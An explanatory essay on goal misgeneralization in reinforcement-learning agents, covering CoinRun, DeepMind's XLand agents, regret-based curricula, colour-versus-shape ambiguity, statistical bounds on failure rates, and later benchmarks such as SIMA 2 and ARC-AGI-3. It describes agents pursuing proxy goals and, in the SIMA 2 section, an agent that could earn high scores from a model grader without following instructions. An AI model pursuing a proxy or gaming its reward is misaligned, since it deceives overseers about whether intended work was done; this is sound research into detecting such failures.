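Variety in training helps only if it separates the proxy from the intended goal. The CoinRun levels varied widely in terrain and enemies, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

Imagine three sets of XLand training games, each with four objects on four platforms:

- In the first set, the formula always names the purple sphere, which is the only sphere and the only purple object. It is always on the highest platform.
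- The second set is the same, except that the objects swap platforms at random.
- In the third set, the objects are a purple sphere, a purple cube, a yellow sphere and a yellow cube. They swap platforms at random, and the formula is equally likely to name any of them.

Here is how often an agent would reach the right object if it always went to the same kind of target.

| Where the agent goes | Nothing varies | Only place varies | Goal, colour, shape and place vary |
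|---|---|---|---|
| The object named in the formula | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The purple sphere | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Any object of the named colour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Any object of the named shape | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The object on the highest platform | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Varying only the place rules out only the proxy based on place. When every feature varies independently, an agent has to use the whole formula to succeed every time. XLand's generator varied all four features, so both XLand agents would have lost a lot of reward by always pursuing the same colour, shape or place.

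But other coincidences remained. The most important was between the formula and the reward, and varying the formulas could not remove it.

The objects also came in only three colours. Neither agent had to tell a purple sphere from a blue one, so the network might treat blue as "purple" too.

The 2021 agent's training excluded tasks where a random policy did well. This filter probably removed many tasks whose goal was already true at the start and likely to stay true. An agent that always begins by moving something loses reward on such tasks, so removing them may have preserved another coincidence, between moving something first and earning reward.

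Every game the 2021 agent trained on ended after two minutes. In training, an agent trying to keep the formula true for two minutes would therefore have earned the same reward as one trying to keep it true for as long as possible.

### Choosing training tasks by regret

Designers who don't know which proxy an agent might learn also don't know which features to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a regret-based curriculum could find the right training tasks automatically.

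In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. An agent that has learned to go to the corner does well in most mazes, but its regret is high in the few where the cheese is somewhere else. A curriculum that favours mazes with high regret will therefore include more of these, until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly by the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, when the agent is in use. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and in each distinguishing level the proxy can cost the agent more than C. For an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere, the average loss of reward compared with the best possible policy can then be

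$$\text{loss in training}\le\alpha,\qquad \text{loss in use}>\beta C$$

Suppose α is 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.9. The agent loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in use. Real training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy.

The alternative is to train for the smallest worst-case regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

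where G is the average regret of policy π when an adversary has chosen the mixture of levels Λ to make that regret as high as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst case is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that has an average regret of at most 0.01 on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use. It can't do badly by the intended goal in the distinguishing levels, because the adversary would have chosen them.

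The researchers tested this in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They first trained agents on levels drawn at random, with these results.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
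| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Judging by these shares, the amount of variety an agent needs depends on the game, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun may not work in other games.

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, 1 per cent was enough for every regret-based method. The most successful method made small random changes to its training levels and calculated the exact maximum reward for each one. It produced the intended behaviour in all three games, even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

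When the researchers replaced the exact calculation with the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level, the same method did worse in Keys and Chests than random training. An agent is unlikely to open many chests by chance in a level that has few of them, so the method underestimated the best possible reward, and therefore the regret, on the levels that mattered. All the methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for them. If training contains none, a method can succeed only by creating some.

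### How similar was AdA's curriculum?

Robust prioritised level replay, one of the regret-based methods, trains only on an archive of high-regret levels, as AdA's curriculum did. It was the least reliable of these methods when it had to estimate the best reward from experience. It can also replay only levels that the generator has already produced.

AdA's curriculum estimated regret from prediction errors, a method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test. The CoinRun agent's behaviour suggests that this method could work for a while. The agent's network predicted high reward at the end of the level even without a coin there, so it would have made a large error when no reward came, and a curriculum like AdA's would probably have picked that level. But if the network learned to predict no reward there before the agent changed its behaviour, the curriculum would stop choosing the level.

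The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for AdA because it must allow for the regret that hidden rules make unavoidable. The curriculum could not address reward-seeking, since XLand 2.0 had no tasks in which the formula and the reward disagreed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and that the reward in those levels is correct.

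### Goals left over from earlier training

The order of training tasks can matter as well as their selection. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve had one goal throughout. The other 96 trained on one goal and then on a second, which was sometimes the same. The researchers then gave every agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 mazes per pairing.

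The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90 per cent of held-out pairings, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

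Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. Here is a simplified version with a target of 1, in which the agent learns colour and shape equally fast.

| Feature | After training on a blue cross | After further training on a red cross | After training only on a red cross |
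|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because of its shape, so training adds only another 0.5, split equally between colour and shape. Afterwards, the agent would choose a blue ring over a red one, although its most recent goal was red. The full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, successfully predicted the choices of two-stage agents even when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

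The study covers one type of network in one kind of maze, and its agents trained on at most two goals. The XLand agents trained on a huge mixture of goals, so a single early goal is less likely to have left a lasting preference.

### Does variety only move the ambiguity elsewhere?

One objection to all these remedies is that removing one coincidence leaves others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared at random places in a maze, so location could not serve as a proxy for the goal. But the target was always both yellow and a line, so training did not separate colour from shape. When they then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

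Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a further ambiguity within colour. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow line shows up in both red and green, so the agent can learn to find it through either channel. If it relies on red, it can detect a yellow gem but not a green line. Agents trained identically except for the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels, ended up with different preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

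This result limits what we can learn from repeated training runs. AdA's scores hardly differed between five random starting points, but the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and agents with similar scores on such tasks can still respond differently to a feature that never varied in training. Not all agents rely more on colour, and Brown and Young's generally relied more on shape.

Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training but acknowledge that designers can't anticipate every feature that might change. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the user always met friends in restaurants, the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. It would then keep booking them when she wanted video calls.

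Varied training can't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but it can still help. An agent that has learned to look for the coin is better than one that runs to the wall, even if it might confuse the coin with another yellow object. The remaining ambiguity causes trouble only if the relevant feature changes when the agent is in use.

A little variety in training can also affect how an agent behaves well outside the range it was trained on. In their own version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent then found it anywhere in the level. But in another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

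Another way to resolve an ambiguity is to ask a person. The company Aligned AI developed a proprietary method that Armstrong and colleagues tested in CoinRun. The method used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. After a person chose between them and the agent trained on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. This result comes from a company's report on its own product, tested in a game with one well-known ambiguity.

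An XLand formula similarly shows the agent that the purple sphere matters and the platform doesn't. But it can't specify anything its vocabulary can't express, such as whether a blue sphere counts as purple.

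## How much do the XLand agents tell us about how often training produces the intended goal?

CoinRun shows that training can produce a wrong goal, and the XLand results are roughly what we would expect if training had produced the intended one. To say how often each happens, we need a base rate, which here is the share of training runs that produce a wrong goal. We have to count training runs rather than tasks because each run produces one set of weights, which the agent keeps however many tasks it plays.

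Both XLand agents received goals that changed from game to game, so they are also poor evidence about training runs with a single unstated goal.

### Two agents or 11,746 tasks?

Suppose, generously, that neither XLand agent ever failed because it was pursuing a wrong goal. Stooke and colleagues concluded that the 2021 agent failed completely on only a small percentage of tasks, which they described as impossible for people, but neither team systematically broke down failures by cause.

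If each training run has a probability p of producing a wrong goal, the chance of seeing no wrong goals in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| What we count | n | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two XLand agents | 2 | 78% |
| Ten independent agents | 10 | 26% |
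| Fifty-nine independent agents | 59 | 5% |
| The 2021 agent's test pairs of world and game | 1,678 | 0.18% |
| The 2021 agent's test tasks | 11,746 | 0.03% |

Two successful agents are too few to rule out that three training runs in four go wrong, but that doesn't make such a high rate likely.

The figure of 0.03 per cent is calculated as if a separately trained agent had played each task. If half of all training runs produced an agent that follows its formula, and the other half produced one that always chases purple objects, a researcher who happened to test an agent of the first kind would see no goal failures in 11,746 tasks. Based on the number of tasks, the researcher would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

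Statisticians correct for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks played by the same agent. If ρ is 1, the 11,746 tasks count as a single observation. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they count as about 10, and the upper bound is roughly 26 per cent.

The task count is some evidence of how reliable this one agent is on tasks like those in the test. Even for that purpose, the 1,678 pairs of world and game are a safer count, because seven tasks share each pair.

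The AdA team trained a separate agent for two players and repeated one version five times, but these runs aren't independent enough to raise the count of agents above two. They shared an environment, a reward rule and a way of stating goals, so a coincidence in XLand that misled one agent could easily have misled the others. Even the 2021 agent and AdA aren't fully independent, since the same laboratory built both in versions of the same environment.

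### Which agents get published?

The 2021 agent also came from a selection process in which its team copied the better agents and used the best ones as teachers. Suppose a team trains eight agents independently, and half of all runs learn a proxy that lowers the validation score. The chance that all eight do so is 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4 per cent, so the team will almost always have a good agent to keep. That agent's success is therefore weak evidence of how often a single run succeeds. Selection also can't remove a proxy that earns full reward on the validation tasks, and a teacher might pass such a proxy on to its students.

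Selective publication also distorts the apparent failure rate. Laboratories have more reason to announce an agent that works than one that doesn't, while researchers who study wrong goals look for failures or build environments that produce them. If 20 of 100 training projects ended with a wrong goal, and laboratories published 40 of the 80 successes and 2 of the 20 failures, the failure rate in their papers would be 2 in 42, or about 5 per cent. If researchers who study wrong goals wrote up ten of the failures, the rate in their papers would be 100 per cent. Both figures are far from the true rate of 20 per cent, and a reader couldn't correct either without knowing how many projects went unpublished.

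The papers on wrong goals do measure something useful. For a wrong goal that comes from a coincidence in training, we can split the base rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{wrong goal})=P(\text{coincidence in training})\times P(\text{agent learns the proxy}\mid\text{coincidence})$$

Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the end of every training level, so every training environment in their experiment contained a coincidence between the coin and the end of the level. Studies that train hundreds of agents in such environments can estimate well how often agents learn the wrong goal when a coincidence of this kind is present. But the base rate also depends on how many real training environments contain one. If agents learn the wrong goal in 90 per cent of such cases, the base rate would be 4.5 per cent if 5 per cent of real training environments contain such a coincidence, and 72 per cent if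 80 per cent do.

### Would the tests have found a wrong goal?

A clean result counts for less if the test was unlikely to reveal the problem. Let d be the chance that a test exposes a wrong goal when the agent has one. If we begin with probability p that the agent has a wrong goal and then see no sign of it, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Here is how much a clean XLand result would change our minds about three possible wrong goals, starting from a probability of 50 per cent. The first two values of d are invented for illustration.

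| Possible wrong goal | d | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Going to purple objects whatever the formula | 95% | 5% |
| Always moving something first, even when the formula is already true | 20% | 44% |
| Seeking reward and using the formula only as a clue to it | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, d is zero because the formula and the reward agreed in every test, so any number of clean tasks would leave the probability unchanged. Testing more agents would make up for a weak test only slowly. Clean results from 59 independent agents put the failure rate below 5 per cent if the test always catches a wrong goal, but only below about 50 per cent if it catches one in ten.

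### Open versions of XLand

Outside researchers have not been able to repeat the XLand tests. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, reported that the environment was not public, and Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, reported that its source code was unavailable. Without the environment, even someone who had the trained networks could not repeat the tests. The measurements of both agents therefore come from DeepMind, which built them.

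Researchers have since tested other agents on unfamiliar tasks. They did not count wrong goals, so their results don't narrow the bounds above, but they show how well agents perform when they are told the goal and when they have to infer it.

XLand-MiniGrid is a free, much simplified substitute for XLand in which a single agent moves around a flat grid. It keeps the production rules but leaves out co-players and generated terrain. In the main experiments, Nikulin and colleagues hid both the rules and the goal, so the agent had to infer the goal from its rewards over repeated trials. Neither XLand project tested whether an agent could infer an unstated goal.

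Goals in XLand-MiniGrid come in types, such as holding an object, standing next to one, or placing one object directly above another. The researchers removed some of these types from training, then tested the agents on 4,096 tasks with the removed types, running 25 trials per task. Averaged over three training runs, the agents did much worse on the unseen types than on the familiar ones. They did worse even in the simplest set of tasks, which has no production rules to discover.

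The held-out goals here differed more from the training goals than XLand's did, because XLand's tests only recombined familiar relations. But we can't tell from the scores why the agents failed. They may have kept pursuing the types of goal that were rewarded in training, which would be goal misgeneralization, or they may have explored too little to find the new ones, which would not.

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which the agent received its goal and all the rules. After training on 65,536 tasks, it solved some of the simpler ones among 1,024 new tasks, though not optimally. It scored close to zero on the hardest fifth even though it had been told the goal, and the most obvious explanation is lack of skill.

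In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) had more success with stated goals. They trained their agent on about 65,000 tasks in a simpler, one-room layout and reported that it handled new tasks "quite well". They then hid the goal, trained the agent further on each of nearly 30,000 tasks separately, and recorded how it improved.

These records served as training data for Algorithm Distillation, a method in which a network learns to predict an agent's next action from its past actions and rewards. Because the recorded agents improve over time, a network that imitates them well should also improve as it attempts a new task. On 1,024 unseen tasks with hidden goals, the network's average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. Agents trained separately on the tasks in the dataset had finished with an average reward of about 0.9. A second method, the Decision-Pretrained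 Transformer, showed no ability to learn during the test, even on the simplest tasks.

Both open projects suggest that inferring an unstated goal was hard for agents of this kind in 2023 and 2024. But the agents were simpler than AdA, so we can't attribute their lower scores to the hidden goals alone.

### Skill with a fixed goal

Each level in Kinetix is a two-dimensional physical puzzle in which the agent controls motors and thrusters attached to anything from a car to a walking robot. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from any red ones, so held-out levels test only skill.

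Matthews and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 levels designed by hand. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones on the first attempt, but made slow and uneven progress on the large ones. On one large level, a car must back away from the target to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained on that level alone for a billion steps never reached the target, while the general agent, trained only on the random levels, reached it about 5 per cent of the time. Such cases occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels.

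In one experiment that bears on goals, the researchers fixed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the screen, at a random horizontal position, and checked whether the agent moved underneath it. The agent did so accurately with a car and less accurately with randomly assembled bodies. So it was tracking the target rather than moving in one direction like the CoinRun agent. However, the target's colour never varied in training, so the result can't show what the agent would do with a target of another colour.

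Kinetix also gives a reason to be cautious about automatic curricula. In preliminary experiments, prioritised level replay, the method behind AdA's curriculum, did no better than choosing levels at random. A method based on learnability worked better. The researchers released their code and trained models, so others can check these agents for wrong goals.

### Goals stated in ordinary language

DeepMind's SIMA 2, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), is a closer successor to the XLand agents because it acts in three-dimensional worlds and receives its goal as an input. The worlds are mostly commercial video games, and the goal is an instruction in ordinary language. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, that DeepMind trained further on recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning.

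The team tested SIMA 2 on two games held out of this further training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, such as mining coal and fighting zombies. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of two kinds. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from ASKA.

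This tests whether an agent follows a stated goal, and the goals are far less restricted than XLand's formulas. SIMA 2 can act on the instruction "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", and on instructions in French, although its training in games used only English. Much of this understanding comes from Gemini, which was trained on text about the world, including Minecraft, before it played any games. But without training in games, the version of Gemini underlying SIMA 2 completed only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

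The SIMA team warned against comparing the agent's scores directly with people's, because people more often failed by running out of time and the agent more often failed by exploring poorly. If that is right, many of the agent's failures were capability failures, but the team left a quantitative breakdown of the failures to future work.

In some tests, the team also limited how many actions SIMA 2 could take after finishing a task, to check that it recognised success. This resembles the evidence from the 2021 agent's cube puzzle. But SIMA 2's training examples included moments of standing still after a task was done, so it may have learned to stop by imitation.

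In a further experiment, the reward could fail to match the instruction. SIMA 2 practised in ASKA while a Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's scores rose until all of them passed 50, the threshold for success. The scoring model can misjudge a video, so an agent trained this way could learn to earn high scores without following the instruction. That failure would come from incorrect reward rather than goal misgeneralization, and higher scores from the same model couldn't rule it out.

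### Games where the player has to find the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people and AI systems play on a grid of coloured cells. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers never tell the player what it has to achieve. The official instructions to a model say only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The player has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) gives this as a reason the games are useful for studying human exploration.

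Some researchers give models a little more help. The instructions reproduced in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) include the advice that later levels often build on earlier ones, but the general description doesn't explain what counts as winning.

The test therefore measures whether a model can infer an unstated goal. The designers keep 110 of the 135 games private, and they deliberately made these different from the public ones. If a person completes a level in h actions and the model completes it in a, the model scores (h/a)<sup>2</sup> for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes complete the first one by luck.

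When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra reached 99.9 per cent with a harness specific to OpenAI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

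The harness can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores when it could keep its previous reasoning and compress older material. Some low scores on this test may therefore reflect poor memory more than an inability to infer goals.

Even with the standard harness, Astra's score shows that a current model can often work out an unstated goal, at least in small, predictable puzzles. But the instructions tell it to win, and the game moves to the next level after each win, so the model can check its guesses as it plays. The CoinRun agent was not told to look for a goal, and its weights were fixed by the time the coin moved. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a model can find out what its designers want in a game, but the model could still have learned to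 pursue something else.
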